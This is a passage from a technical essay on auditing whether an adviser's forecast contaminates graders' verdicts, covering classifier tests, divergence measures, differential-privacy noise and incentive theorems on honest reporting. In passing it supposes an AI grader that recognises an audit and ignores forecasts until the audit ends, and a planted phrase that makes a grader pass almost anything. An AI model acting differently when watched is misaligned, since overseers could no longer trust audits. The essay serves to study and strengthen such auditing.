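The formula 2A − 1 is valid only with equal numbers of findings from both conditions. If 900 of 1,000 findings come from graders who saw the forecast, a classifier that always guesses "forecast" is right 90% of the time, and the formula gives a meaningless 0.80. Michel and Näf calculate the accuracy separately for each group, add the two figures and subtract 1. For this classifier the result is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, as it should be. Unequal groups can still cause problems in training. According to *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019), a random forest, a popular kind of classifier, may guess the larger group every time. The simplest solution is to use groups of equal size.

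Most classifiers produce a probability, and the auditor turns it into a guess with a cutoff, usually 0.5. A cutoff of 0.5 can miss an influence that is rare but distinctive. In an example by Michel and Näf, two groups of 10,000 data points have the same distribution, except that about 1% of the second group comes from a different one. With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier labels 9,971 of the 20,000 points correctly, slightly worse than chance. With a cutoff of 0.7, it assigns only 88 points to the second group, but 75 of them belong there.

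Michel and Näf's main method considers every possible cutoff and widens the margin of error to allow for the search. In this example it gives a lower bound of 0.0022, compared with zero for the usual cutoff. The true value is at most 0.01. If the auditor had chosen a cutoff of 0.7 in advance, the normal approximation would have given a bound of about 0.005, so the search lowers the bound. The auditor can avoid much of this reduction by choosing the cutoff on the training data, as Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues (2025) do in *PolyGraph Discrepancy*, a study of programs that generate networks such as molecules. For the billing grader, a rare sign might be an unusual phrase that the grader copies from the forecast into one finding in a hundred.

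Chen and Lei avoid choosing a cutoff by using AUC, which here measures how well the classifier ranks findings with the forecast above those without it. If the total variation is D, the AUC can be as high as ½ + D − D²/2, so 2 × AUC − 1 is not a lower bound on total variation, as it would be if the AUC were an accuracy. An AUC of 0.60 guarantees a total variation of at least about 0.11, whereas an accuracy of 0.60 guarantees at least 0.20. Chen and Lei's conversion formula is correct only for a distance twice as large as the total variation used here, so an auditor who applied it unchanged would also get 0.20 from the AUC.

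Their method can also test whether the difference exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance, instead of whether it is exactly zero.

### Other measures of difference

The Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences are alternatives to total variation for comparing two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average of log₂(P(y)/Q(y)) over labels y drawn from P. It measures how strongly a typical label from P is evidence for P over Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of P and Q from their half-and-half mixture. It equals the information, from 0 to 1 bit, that one label gives about whether the grader saw the forecast.

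| Pass rate without the forecast | Pass rate with the forecast | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Kullback–Leibler, with from without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.119 |
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.108 | Infinite |

The forecast adds 20 points to the pass rate in both rows. An adviser who earns a fixed bonus for each pass gains the same amount from both, which is a good reason to use total variation when money depends on the verdict. The other two measures are higher in the second row because the influence is easier to detect there. A grader without the forecast never passes such a project, so a single pass shows that the forecast influenced the grader.

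An auditor can also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to estimate how many verdicts to collect. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2026) proves that if both distributions are known and their divergence is d bits, ln(1/e) / (d ln 2) independent verdicts from one condition are enough to identify that condition with an error rate of at most e. For a 5% error rate, 143 verdicts are enough in the first row and about 40 in the second, though fewer may suffice.

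A classifier can also give a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Krimmel and colleagues take the probability that the classifier gave to the correct condition, average its base-2 logarithm over the test set, and add 1. Unlike the accuracy bound, this one gets worse if the classifier is overconfident. If a classifier is right 60% of the time and always gives its guess a probability of 0.6, the bound is 1 + 0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.029. If it always gives its guess a probability of 0.9 instead, the bound is −0.42, which is useless. The accuracy bound on total variation is 0.20 in both cases because it uses only the guesses.

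Converting one measure into another loses a lot of precision. *A Lower Bound on Arbitrary f-Divergences in Terms of the Total Variation* (Bröcker, 2009) shows that a given total variation sets a minimum for every f-divergence. But a total variation of 0.20 is compatible with a Jensen–Shannon divergence anywhere from 0.029 to 0.20. An auditor who needs the total variation should therefore estimate it directly.

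The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the hardest of the three to estimate. Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025), in *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, note that popular estimators of it vary a lot from sample to sample and can't give values much above the logarithm of the sample size. With 1,000 labels, this limit is about 10 bits, even if the true value is infinite. They instead use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to calculate a lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

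Another approach is to estimate the density ratio r(y) = P(y)/Q(y), which is how many times likelier a finding is with the forecast than without it. All three measures can be calculated from this ratio. For example, the total variation is half the average of |r(y) − 1| over findings made without the forecast. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives error rates for such estimates, assuming the ratio stays between fixed positive limits. That assumption fails if some findings appear only when the grader has read the forecast.

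Errors in the estimated ratio can also make influence appear where there is none. Suppose the forecast has no effect, so the true ratio is always 1, but the estimates are 0.8 for half the findings and 1.2 for the other half. The formula then gives a total variation of 0.10. Della Penna recommends using density-ratio estimators for lower bounds only if they are calibrated. The auditor can avoid the problem by using the ratio only to guess the condition ("forecast" when the ratio is above 1) and then counting the correct guesses on new findings. This gives the accuracy bound again.

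### How a classifier can raise a false alarm

A classifier can use any difference between the two sets of findings, including ones the auditor created by accident. The simplest mistake is to test the classifier on the findings it was trained on. A flexible classifier can memorise them all and score 100%, which would suggest total control over the grader.

All the findings about a project should go in the same set, either training or test, because a classifier that recognises projects can mislead the auditor in two ways. Suppose a judge grades 50 migration projects ten times each with the forecast, and 50 others ten times each without it. If the auditor splits the 1,000 findings at random, the classifier can learn which projects had a forecast and recognise them in the test set. It will then be right almost every time, even if the judge ignored the forecasts. The opposite can happen when the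 judge grades each project once in each condition. If one of a project's two findings is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a classifier that has memorised the project will guess the wrong condition, which can hide a real influence.

Setting aside half the projects for testing wastes data. Chen and Lei therefore use cross-fitting, in which the auditor divides the projects into several parts and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the others. Their confidence bounds for the combined result require a stable classifier, meaning one that changes very little when one training example changes.

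An auditor can also get a false alarm by trying many classifiers and reporting the best. If 20 unrelated classifiers guess at random on 1,000 findings, the best will typically be right about 53% of the time, for an apparent influence of 0.06. Krimmel and colleagues compare several ways of describing their data within the training half, then test only the best one on the other half. An auditor could choose the same way between, say, the length of a finding, its vocabulary and an embedding of its text. Krimmel and colleagues found that an accurate result required several hundred samples.

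Formatting can also reveal the condition. If the files with forecasts have an extra page, one grader may cite "page 12" where another cites "page 11" for the same server log. The auditor's software may also cut off long answers in only one condition. To check for such problems, the auditor can replace the forecast with an irrelevant page of the same length and rerun the whole procedure. If the classifier still beats chance, it is probably detecting the format.

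Some real differences between findings are harmless because they don't affect the score. Suppose 30% of the graders who saw the forecast mention it in their findings, none of those who didn't see it do, and the findings are otherwise the same. A classifier that looks for the word "forecast" will be right 65% of the time, so the total variation of the written findings is at least 0.30. But if the adviser's pay depends only on whether the migration passed, these mentions don't affect it. The auditor should therefore give the classifier only the project file and the part of the finding that determines the score.

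Repeated gradings of a few projects are as misleading here as in the earlier tests. The bound of 0.15 assumed 1,000 independent guesses. Suppose instead that the findings came from 20 projects, with 50 findings each. If the correlation between the classifier's successes on the same project is 0.1, the 1,000 guesses are equivalent to about 170 independent ones by Kish's formula, and the bound falls to 0.08. If the correlation is 0.3, the bound is zero. As before, resampling whole projects gives a suitable margin of error.

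Finally, the classifier should judge one finding at a time. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025), a study of how to tell human judgements from those of AI models, shows that detection gets easier as the number of judgements in a group grows. Suppose the pass rate is 70% with the forecast and 50% without it. Given one verdict, a classifier can be right 60% of the time, but given 25 verdicts from the same condition, it can be right about 85% of the time. The formula then gives 0.70, the total variation between batches of 25 verdicts, although the influence on each verdict is still 0.20.

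## What an audit cannot rule out, and what design can guarantee

In a well-controlled audit, a classifier that reliably beats chance shows that the forecast influenced the findings, but one that fails may have missed the influence. For example, a classifier that only counts words can't detect a change in their order, however many findings it is given.

Audits of privacy software show that a weak test can understate a violation or miss it. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes tests of a program that trains AI models and should limit how much any one training example affects the result. The claimed limit was 1.27 on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no effect, but the code contained an error. The older methods detected the violation but gave lower bounds under 10, which might have suggested that the program still offered some protection. The strongest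 method gave a lower bound above 35, which means practically no protection. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports that an older audit of a similar error found a violation only when the claimed limit was small, while a newer audit found one at every setting.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues more generally that giving different answers to two inputs shows that a model can tell them apart, but giving the same answer doesn't show that it can't. A model can always answer as if it hadn't detected the difference, so a grader that recognised an audit could ignore the forecasts until the audit was over. The paper also shows that an extra observer helps only if it can distinguish inputs that the existing observers confuse, so a second classifier is useful only if it can distinguish findings that the first classifier can't.

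### When an audit can set an upper limit

In the simplest case, an auditor can do better. Take one finished migration, one optimistic forecast, one pessimistic forecast and an AI judge that can only pass or fail the project. The judge grades the file 1,000 times with each forecast and passes it about half the time in both conditions. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.022,

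and 1.96 standard errors are 4.4 percentage points, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the total variation is below about 0.044. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 19,000 gradings with each forecast.

This limit applies only to one project and one pair of forecasts. It is much harder to obtain when the label can take many values or the adviser can write many different reports.

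### A label with a million possible values

Suppose the grader fills in a checklist of 20 yes-or-no items, such as whether the invoices went out and whether the reporting module moved, and the adviser's pay depends on the whole checklist. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to fill it in.

Suppose an indifferent grader ignores the forecast and is equally likely to return any of the million checklists. A captured grader ticks an even number of boxes after an optimistic forecast and an odd number after a pessimistic one, but otherwise ticks at random. The total variation distance between the checklists returned after the two forecasts is 0 for the indifferent grader and 1 for the captured one. But both graders tick each box half the time after either forecast, and any set of 19 or fewer boxes has the same joint distribution for both. An auditor who compares boxes singly or in pairs will therefore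 find no sign that the captured grader's judgements depend on the forecast.

Counting the ticks would expose the captured grader quickly, but only if the auditor thinks to do it. The million checklists can be divided into two equal halves in a vast number of other ways, most of which follow no simple rule. An auditor who doesn't know which division to look for has to wait for a checklist to repeat. If the same checklist turns up after both forecasts, the grader can't be fully captured. Until a checklist repeats, either grader could have produced everything the auditor has seen.

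The birthday paradox applies to repeated checklists. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. One hundred checklists from each forecast form 19,900 pairs, but each pair has only about a one-in-a-million chance of matching. All 200 checklists will therefore be different about 98% of the time, whichever grader filled them in. With 1,000 from each forecast, as in the pass-or-fail audit, an indifferent grader still has a 39% chance of never returning the same checklist after both forecasts.

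Statisticians have worked out how the required number of samples grows with the number of possible labels, n. The figures below show only the rough scale, because they omit constant factors and the size of the difference the auditor wants to detect.

| What the auditor wants to distinguish | Samples needed | With 2²⁰ labels |
|---|---|---|
| A distribution that is exactly uniform from one that is far from uniform | √n | 1,000 |
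| Two identical distributions from two that are far apart | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Two distributions that are close from two that are about twice as far apart | n / log n | 76,000 |

*Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) explains that the first row follows from the birthday argument. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010) gives the method for the second row, which counts repeats within each group and between the groups. If the two distributions are the same, repeats between the groups should be about as common as repeats within them. However, this count measures the sum of the squared differences in probability, which can be tiny even when the distributions don't overlap. For the captured grader, the square root of that sum is only 0.002, although the total variation is 1. Drawing conclusions about total variation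 therefore requires many more samples.

The last row is closest to what an auditor usually wants, since few graders are completely unaffected by what they read. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) examines how many more samples a test needs if it must allow for small differences. When the acceptable distance is half the unacceptable one, the number of samples must grow almost in proportion to the number of labels.

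Real findings are easier to compare than arbitrary checklists because similar findings tend to mean similar things. If the forecast makes graders write "clean-up" more often, a classifier can learn this even if no page appears twice, so a modest sample can be enough to prove influence. But an upper limit on the influence has to cover every pattern, including those the classifier can't represent. The company can make this limit much easier to obtain by basing the adviser's pay on a pass-or-fail verdict instead of the whole checklist.

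### A limit on measuring information

An auditor might instead measure the mutual information between reports and findings, the average amount a finding reveals about the report. With two forecasts, this is at most one bit, but a grader who copies a random 100-bit reference code from each forecast reveals 100 bits. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that an auditor may be unable to establish even a lower bound on such a large amount.

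They consider any method that gives a correct lower bound at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. Given N samples, where N is at least 50, such a method will return a bound of at most

2 ln N + 5

at least 96% of the time. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. With 1,000 samples, the limit is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits. A bound of 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

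By the same birthday argument, N samples with no repeats could have come from a distribution with an enormous number of values or from one with only a fixed multiple of N² values. The smaller distribution can carry at most about 2 ln N nats plus a constant, so a method that must be correct for both can't report more than that.

The limit applies when the auditor assumes nothing about the data, as with a set of old reports from unknown sources. An auditor who generates the reference codes knows their distribution and can get a much larger bound by checking how often the right code appears in the finding.

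### Reports that nobody tried

Even with a pass-or-fail verdict, an audit can miss a harmful report by never trying it. Suppose 1% of the forecasts on the auditor's list contain a phrase that makes the grader pass almost anything. If the auditor draws 100 forecasts at random, the chance of missing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. It takes 299 draws to bring that chance below 5%. If only one forecast in a million contains the phrase, a random audit of any realistic size will almost certainly miss it.

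The adviser doesn't choose forecasts at random. An adviser who discovers the phrase can use it every time, so its rarity on the auditor's list offers no protection. A clean random sample is therefore weak evidence about the worst case.

An auditor who tests only a few forecasts of each kind is assuming that similar forecasts have similar effects. This is risky with AI judges, because even a paraphrase can change their verdicts. Restricting what the adviser can submit to the grader is safer. If the forecast must be a whole-number percentage with no text, there are only 101 possible reports, and the auditor can test them all on a given project.

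### Two clean parts and a contaminated label

Many labels combine several judgements. Suppose one grader judges the migration's reliability and another its completeness, and the adviser earns a bonus if the two verdicts agree. The reliability grader decides by tossing a fair coin. The completeness grader sees the result, then gives the same verdict if the forecast was optimistic and the opposite verdict if it was pessimistic.

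| | Optimistic forecast | Pessimistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability grader passes the project | 50% | 50% |
| Completeness grader passes the project | 50% | 50% |
| The verdicts agree | 100% | 0% |

An auditor who tests each grader separately will find a total variation of zero for both, even though the forecast completely determines the bonus. Della Penna gives an abstract version of this example to show that clean components don't guarantee a clean label. The example works like the checklist with an even or odd number of ticks, but with two boxes instead of 20.

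Della Penna proves that the leakage of the combined label is at most the sum of the components' leakages if the components are independent once the report and the rest of the evidence are fixed. For example, two components with leakages of 0.03 and 0.05 give a label with a leakage of at most 0.08. The company can secure independence by running the graders separately, with their own random draws and no access to each other's verdicts. Without independence, the auditor has to test the combined label.

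### Withholding the report

The simplest guarantee comes from keeping the report, and every trace of it, away from the grader. For a fixed decision, the report then has no influence on the verdict, as conditional influence-freedom requires. This holds for every project, label and wording, including wordings nobody has tried.

The company has to enforce this by controlling the grader's access to the files, because a grader told to ignore the forecast may not do so. The drawback, as with the finance director's email, is that the grader also loses any true facts that only the adviser supplied.

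### Limiting the effect of a report with noise

A company that wants the grader to read the report can limit its effect by adding randomness. Differential privacy, a method for protecting people in databases, provides a way to calculate how much. A differentially private program gives nearly the same distribution of results whether or not the database contains a particular person's record. Della Penna applies the same condition to the adviser's report. With the decision and all other evidence fixed, the label Y must satisfy

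P(Y ∈ A | r) ≤ e^δ × P(Y ∈ A | r′)

for every set of verdicts A and any two reports r and r′. A smaller δ means a stricter limit, and at δ = 0 the report has no effect.

To turn this into a limit on leakage, use a reference label from the same grader reading a fixed placeholder, r′. Dividing both sides by e^δ shows that P(Y ∈ A | r′) is at least e^(−δ) × P(Y ∈ A | r). Therefore

P(Y ∈ A | r) − P(Y ∈ A | r′) ≤ (1 − e^(−δ)) × P(Y ∈ A | r) ≤ 1 − e^(−δ).

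The same argument works with the two reports swapped, so the total variation is at most 1 − e^(−δ). At δ = 0.2, this is 0.18. Applying the condition to the opposite event as well gives a tighter limit, (e^δ − 1) / (e^δ + 1), which is 0.10 for the same δ.

The simplest way to meet the condition for a pass-or-fail verdict is randomised response. The grader decides as usual, and then a random device reverses the verdict with probability f. In the worst case, the grader always passes the migration after the optimistic forecast and always fails it after the pessimistic one. The recorded pass rates are then 1 − f and f, and the condition requires

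(1 − f) / f ≤ e^δ, or f ≥ 1 / (1 + e^δ).

At δ = 0.2, the device has to reverse 45% of the verdicts. Even just to keep the total variation below 0.18, it would have to reverse 41%.

This destroys most of the useful information in the verdict. A grader who was right 90% of the time would now be right 54% of the time. If the grader used to pass 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, the recorded pass rates would be 54% and 46%. Because this difference is a tenth as large and each verdict is less predictable, the company would need about 280 times as many projects to measure it with the same relative precision. The noise also weakens the effects of the forecast and the server logs by the same factor, so the forecast matters as much relative to the logs as it did before.

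Adding noise to a panel's total loses less information. Suppose 25 graders vote on the migration and only one of them reads the forecast, which can therefore change the total by at most one vote. A standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution centred at zero, with a scale of 1/δ = 5 votes, and passes the migration if the noisy total is above 12.5. If 22 graders vote to pass it, the noise will overturn the result only about 7% of the time. If the vote is 13 to 12, the noise will overturn it 45% of the time, so close calls are almost random. The guarantee fails if the grader who read the forecast discusses it with the others before they vote.

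Differential privacy is stricter than a limit on leakage. If a forecast raises the pass rate from 0% to 1%, the leakage is only 0.01, but no finite δ satisfies the condition, because a pass is impossible without the forecast. Differential privacy also prevents the trick with the two graders. Once the coin has landed, the forecast determines whether the completeness grader passes the project, so that grader can't meet the condition.

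Della Penna shows that when every stage of a process meets the condition, given the results of the earlier stages, the values of δ add up. The limit can therefore weaken quickly. Ten stages with δ = 0.2 each add up to 2, which allows a leakage of up to 0.86. To keep the total at 0.2 with randomised response, the company would have to reverse 49.5% of the verdicts at each stage.

### Testing the guarantee

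A guarantee applies to the design, but the software may not follow that design. Auditors of privacy software therefore use experiments to try to refute the claimed value of δ (usually called ε in privacy research). *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes such a test as a search for two similar inputs and a set of outputs that together violate the inequality.

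Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, tested a program for training image classifiers with a claimed value of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one deliberately mislabelled image. The error on that image fell below a fixed threshold for 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained without it. If the claim had been true, including the image could have made this result at most about 1.23 times as likely. Even after a generous allowance for chance, it was at least 16 times as likely, so the true value was above 2.79. The programmers had made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096, the number of examples processed together in this test.

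Total variation alone would not have exposed the error. The two rates, 4.9% and 0.2%, differ by less than 5 points, and a true value of 0.21 would allow a larger difference. An auditor testing a claimed δ should therefore check the ratio of the probabilities, especially for rare verdicts.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the image by trying 25 candidates in preliminary runs, then discarded those runs to keep the final test fair. They point out that finding nothing with the chosen image would not have confirmed the guarantee, which covers every possible image. Similarly, a company that plants one persuasive forecast and sees no effect has not ruled out that another forecast would have one.

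More testing from the outside can't fully solve this problem. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can reliably estimate the privacy parameter from outputs alone without further assumptions, because the worst violation may occur on an output too rare to appear in the sample. The 4.4-point limit still holds, since an event that rare hardly affects total variation. Estimation becomes possible if the output probabilities change smoothly, but the provider could be wrong or lying about that too. If the estimate contradicts the provider's claims, at least one of those claims is false, but even if it agrees, the provider may have misled the auditor about smoothness.

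*Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) identifies a related conflict. To catch every violation of a certain size, a test must run the program enough times on each input to reveal the subtlest one, and subtle violations require many runs. Gilbert and McMillan conclude that the verifier must accept a weaker guarantee or the owner must reveal more about the program.

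Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) show in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* how useful it is to inspect a program's internal steps. They run a program on one dataset and record the outputs of the steps that add noise. They then run it on a slightly different dataset but force those steps to return the recorded outputs. Code that should depend only on the noisy outputs must behave identically in both runs, and any difference reveals a leak. They also check whether the inputs to each noisy step differ by more than the noise allows for. They audited 12 open-source libraries and report 13 violations. In one, the code produced a cleaned copy of the data and then used the original by mistake. In another, two steps each used the full privacy allowance, but the program counted it only once.

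A company can easily make the first mistake with a grader, for example by creating a redacted project file and then sending the original. To check for this, the auditor can run the whole process with an optimistic forecast and record the company's decision. The auditor then repeats the process with a pessimistic forecast and the same decision, and compares everything the grader receives in the two runs, character by character. If the grader is not supposed to see the forecast, the two inputs should be identical. This comparison doesn't need a large sample, and it reveals a leak even if this particular grader ignores the leaked forecast. It can still miss a fault that affects only certain reports, such as a filter that removes typed forecasts but not scanned ones.

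This comparison can reveal two of the routes Della Penna warns about: a document that summarises the forecast and a rubric that the report can change. The company can protect the rubric by fixing it before any report arrives and storing a hash of it. The remaining evidence may still reveal what the forecast predicted, but if that evidence is the same whichever forecast the adviser submits, the forecast has no influence through it.

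Comparing the inputs can't reveal influence through training, because that influence is already in the grader. Suppose the company trains its AI grader on old project files that contain the adviser's forecasts and verdicts by people who had read those forecasts. The grader may learn to treat unfinished modules as "minor clean-up", and do so even when it can't see the new forecast. The auditor can test for this by training one copy of the grader with the adviser's old reports and another without them, then comparing their verdicts on new projects. The auditor needs to repeat each kind of training several times, since two runs on the same data may also differ.

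Differential privacy during training gives little protection here if the adviser has submitted many reports. Even if each report's influence is limited to δ = 0.2, the combined limit for 50 reports is 10, which allows a leakage of almost 1. The company would do better to exclude the adviser's reports, and the verdicts of graders who had read them, from the training data.

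## How much influence matters

An audit might find that a forecast moves a grader's pass rate by ten percentage points. That makes the grades less accurate, but whether it also gives the adviser a reason to lie depends on how the company pays the adviser. A theorem by Della Penna shows how much such leakage a payment scheme can tolerate before honest advice may stop being the adviser's best choice.

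### What honesty earns

Suppose the adviser must predict "success" or "failure" for a migration, and earns one unit of money, say $10,000, if the graders' verdict matches the prediction. Graders who haven't read a forecast pass a project like this 40% of the time. The adviser knows this and expects failure. If those graders decide the payment, predicting "failure" earns 0.60 on average and predicting "success" earns 0.40. The difference of 0.20 is the *honest margin*, which is how much more the honest report earns on average than the best false report under the reference label. The *payment range* is the highest possible payment minus the lowest, here 1.

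The adviser may also care about what the company decides. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall, and who therefore gains if a forecast of rain moves the mayor's ceremony indoors. Similarly, suppose a forecast of success wins our adviser a support contract that is worth 0.05 units and has no effect on the migration. This 0.05 is the *outside interest*. Under the reference label, the adviser still does better by being honest, because 0.20 is more than 0.05.

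### The theorem and its proof

The theorem says that leakage reduces the honest margin by at most twice the payment range times the leakage. Honesty therefore remains the best choice whenever

honest margin > outside interest + 2 × payment range × leakage.

The proof starts with a single report. If the actual and reference labels have a total variation distance of ε, we can pair their draws so that the labels differ in only a share ε of the pairs. Where they differ, the payment changes by at most its range, L. Replacing the reference label with the actual label therefore changes the report's expected payment by at most Lε.

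An adviser compares two reports, and leakage can affect the payment for both:

actual margin = (actual pay for honesty) − (actual pay for the lie)
≥ (reference pay for honesty − Lε) − (reference pay for the lie + Lε)
= honest margin − 2Lε.

The bound has a factor of two because the honest adviser can lose Lε while the dishonest one gains Lε. If the reports lead to different decisions, the same argument applies to each decision separately, and averaging over the decisions gives the same bound.

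Three imaginary graders, all with a leakage of 0.10, show how much the actual loss can vary.

| Grader | Pass rate after "failure" | Pass rate after "success" | Honest "failure" earns | False "success" earns | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Follows only "success" | 40% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Follows either forecast | 30% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
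| Lenient whatever it reads | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The lenient grader removes the whole margin of 0.20, which is the maximum of 2 × 1 × 0.10. Della Penna uses a similar example to prove that the factor of 2 can't be made smaller. The grader who follows either forecast is influenced by both, but doesn't change the margin because it favours the honest report as much as the false one.

An auditor who knows only how far apart two reports move the verdicts can calculate the margin from the labels that follow the honest report, then subtract the payment range times that distance. For the grader who follows only "success", this gives 0.20 − 1 × 0.10 = 0.10, as in the table.

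### When the adviser forecasts a probability

Many payment rules penalise forecasters by the squared error of their stated probability, known as the Brier score. These rules reward honesty if the forecaster can't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956.

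Della Penna gives an example of what can happen without it. An adviser who honestly believes a project has a 50% chance of passing expects a penalty of 0.25. Suppose the adviser claims 60% instead, and the claim raises the pass rate to 60%. The expected penalty is then 0.60 × 0.40² + 0.40 × 0.60² = 0.24. The adviser gains only 0.01 from a shift of 0.10, and in general ε² from a shift of ε. The gain is small because the penalty for a 50% forecast is 0.25 whether the project passes or fails, so a change in the pass rate does not affect the honest adviser's expected penalty.

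But 50% is a special case. If the honest probability is 80%, the expected penalty is 0.16. Claiming 90% and raising the pass rate to match reduces it to 0.09, a gain of 0.07. For an honest probability p of at least 50%, the gain is

ε(2p − 1) + ε²,

so away from 50% it is roughly proportional to the shift. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proves a more general result about forecasts that pull the true probability towards themselves. Unless the honest probability is 0%, 50% or 100%, some nearby forecast always earns more than the honest one, under any scoring rule that would normally make honesty the unique best choice.

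Chan's formula for squared error also applies to a grader's pass rate. If the pass rate moves a tenth of the way from 80% towards the forecast, a forecast of about 84% has the lowest expected squared error. If it moves three tenths of the way, a forecast of 100% does.

Squared error also penalises small lies very little. An adviser who misstates a probability by 10 points loses only 0.01 on average. The honest margin over a nearby forecast is therefore close to zero, and the theorem can't rule out every lie if there is any leakage. It can still rule out large lies. With a payment range of 1, a leakage of 0.10 and no outside interest, the adviser can't gain by misstating a probability by more than √0.20, or about 45 points. The success-or-failure scheme has the same weakness when the adviser thinks both outcomes are about equally likely, so a company that wants a guarantee for every project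 has to use the smallest margin the adviser could face.

### The acceptable level of leakage

In our example, the payment range is 1, the honest margin is 0.20, the outside interest is 0.05 and the leakage is 0.10. The margin would have to exceed

0.05 + 2 × 1 × 0.10 = 0.25,

so the guarantee fails. With the lenient grader, lying really does pay. Both forecasts earn 0.50, and the support contract makes "success" the better choice.

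Rearranging the condition gives the acceptable level of leakage:

(honest margin − outside interest) / (2 × payment range) = (0.20 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.075.

The guarantee holds only if the leakage is below this level. Reducing the leakage from 0.10 to 0.08 would not restore it, and Della Penna concludes that a company should either buy enough protection to get below the level or not pay for advice this way. This conclusion is too strict if the company also uses the verdicts for other purposes, because a less contaminated verdict is more useful even without the guarantee.

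A larger honest margin makes more leakage acceptable. When advisers who were each right 70% of the time were scored against the majority of many peers, honest answers received scores about 0.40 higher than reversed ones. With that margin and the same outside interest, the acceptable leakage would be 0.175.

A shared bonus has the opposite effect. Suppose 25 such advisers each receive one unit if their majority answer is right. One adviser's answer matters only if the other 24 split evenly, which happens about 2% of the time. The honest margin is therefore at most 0.02, and an outside interest of 0.05 outweighs it. Della Penna proves that in settings like this the margin shrinks exponentially as the group grows.

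### Using the reference label at random

The company can also reduce the leakage by using the reference label for a random share of payments. If that share is p, the leakage is (1 − p) × 0.10, which is below 0.075 when p is more than a quarter. For example, if the company uses the reference label 30% of the time and the lenient grader otherwise, the project passes 47% of the time. Honesty then earns 0.53 and the lie earns 0.47, a difference of 0.06, which is just enough to outweigh the contract.

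If an ordinary verdict costs $50 and a reference verdict costs $450, using reference verdicts for a quarter of projects raises the average cost per project from $50 to $150.

The adviser must not be able to predict or influence which projects get the reference label. If the company used the label for every fourth project, the adviser could be honest about those projects and lie about the rest. Della Penna therefore requires the projects to be drawn independently of the adviser's report, for instance with a public source of random numbers.

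*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) studies students who grade an assignment as good or bad and earn a reward only if a teaching assistant checks their grade and agrees. If the scheme is designed for it, making the chance of a check depend on the reported grade can reduce the assistant's work while keeping careful, honest grading the student's best choice. However, these students never earn anything from a contaminated label, so the result doesn't show that Della Penna's scheme would still work if its checks depended on the report.

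The company could also follow Gao and colleagues and pay a fixed fee whenever it doesn't use the reference label. The honest margin is then p × 0.20, which exceeds the outside interest of 0.05 if p is more than 0.25, regardless of the ordinary grader's leakage.

| Leakage of the ordinary grader | Reference share needed, contaminated label otherwise | Reference share needed, fixed fee otherwise |
|---|---|---|
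| 0.08 | More than 6% | More than 25% |
| 0.10 | More than 25% | More than 25% |
| 0.15 | More than 50% | More than 25% |

Paying on the contaminated label guarantees some reward for honesty when leakage is below 0.10. Above that level, it can reward lying, and the fixed fee needs fewer reference verdicts.

### Why larger payments may not help

If the company multiplies every payment by c, the honest margin and the payment range both grow by that factor, but the value of the support contract stays the same. The condition becomes

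c × (0.20 − 2 × leakage) > 0.05.

With a leakage of 0.09, the bracket is 0.02, and multiplying the payments by more than 2.5 restores the guarantee. With a leakage of 0.10, the bracket is zero, and no increase in the payments is enough. Above 0.10, larger payments can increase the gain from lying. Suppose a more lenient grader passes the project 55% of the time after either forecast. Lying then earns 0.10 more in payments than honesty, and the contract adds 0.05, for a total gain of 0.15. Doubling the payments raises the total to 0.25.

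Larger payments can therefore outweigh an outside interest only if the grader is free enough of influence and the outside interest doesn't grow with the payments. For example, a supplier whose future contracts depend on the size of the company's budget may gain more from a false forecast as the payments rise.

Boutilier deals with the outside interest directly, by subtracting the estimated value of the decision from the adviser's payment. If the company knows the value of each decision to within a range of width δ, the remaining incentive to lie is at most 2δ. The factor of two arises much as in the leakage theorem, because the company may underestimate the value of lying and overestimate the value of honesty. Using the same point in every range, such as the bottom, reduces the limit to δ. But even a perfect estimate would not ensure honesty under the lenient grader in our table, who pays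 the same for either forecast.

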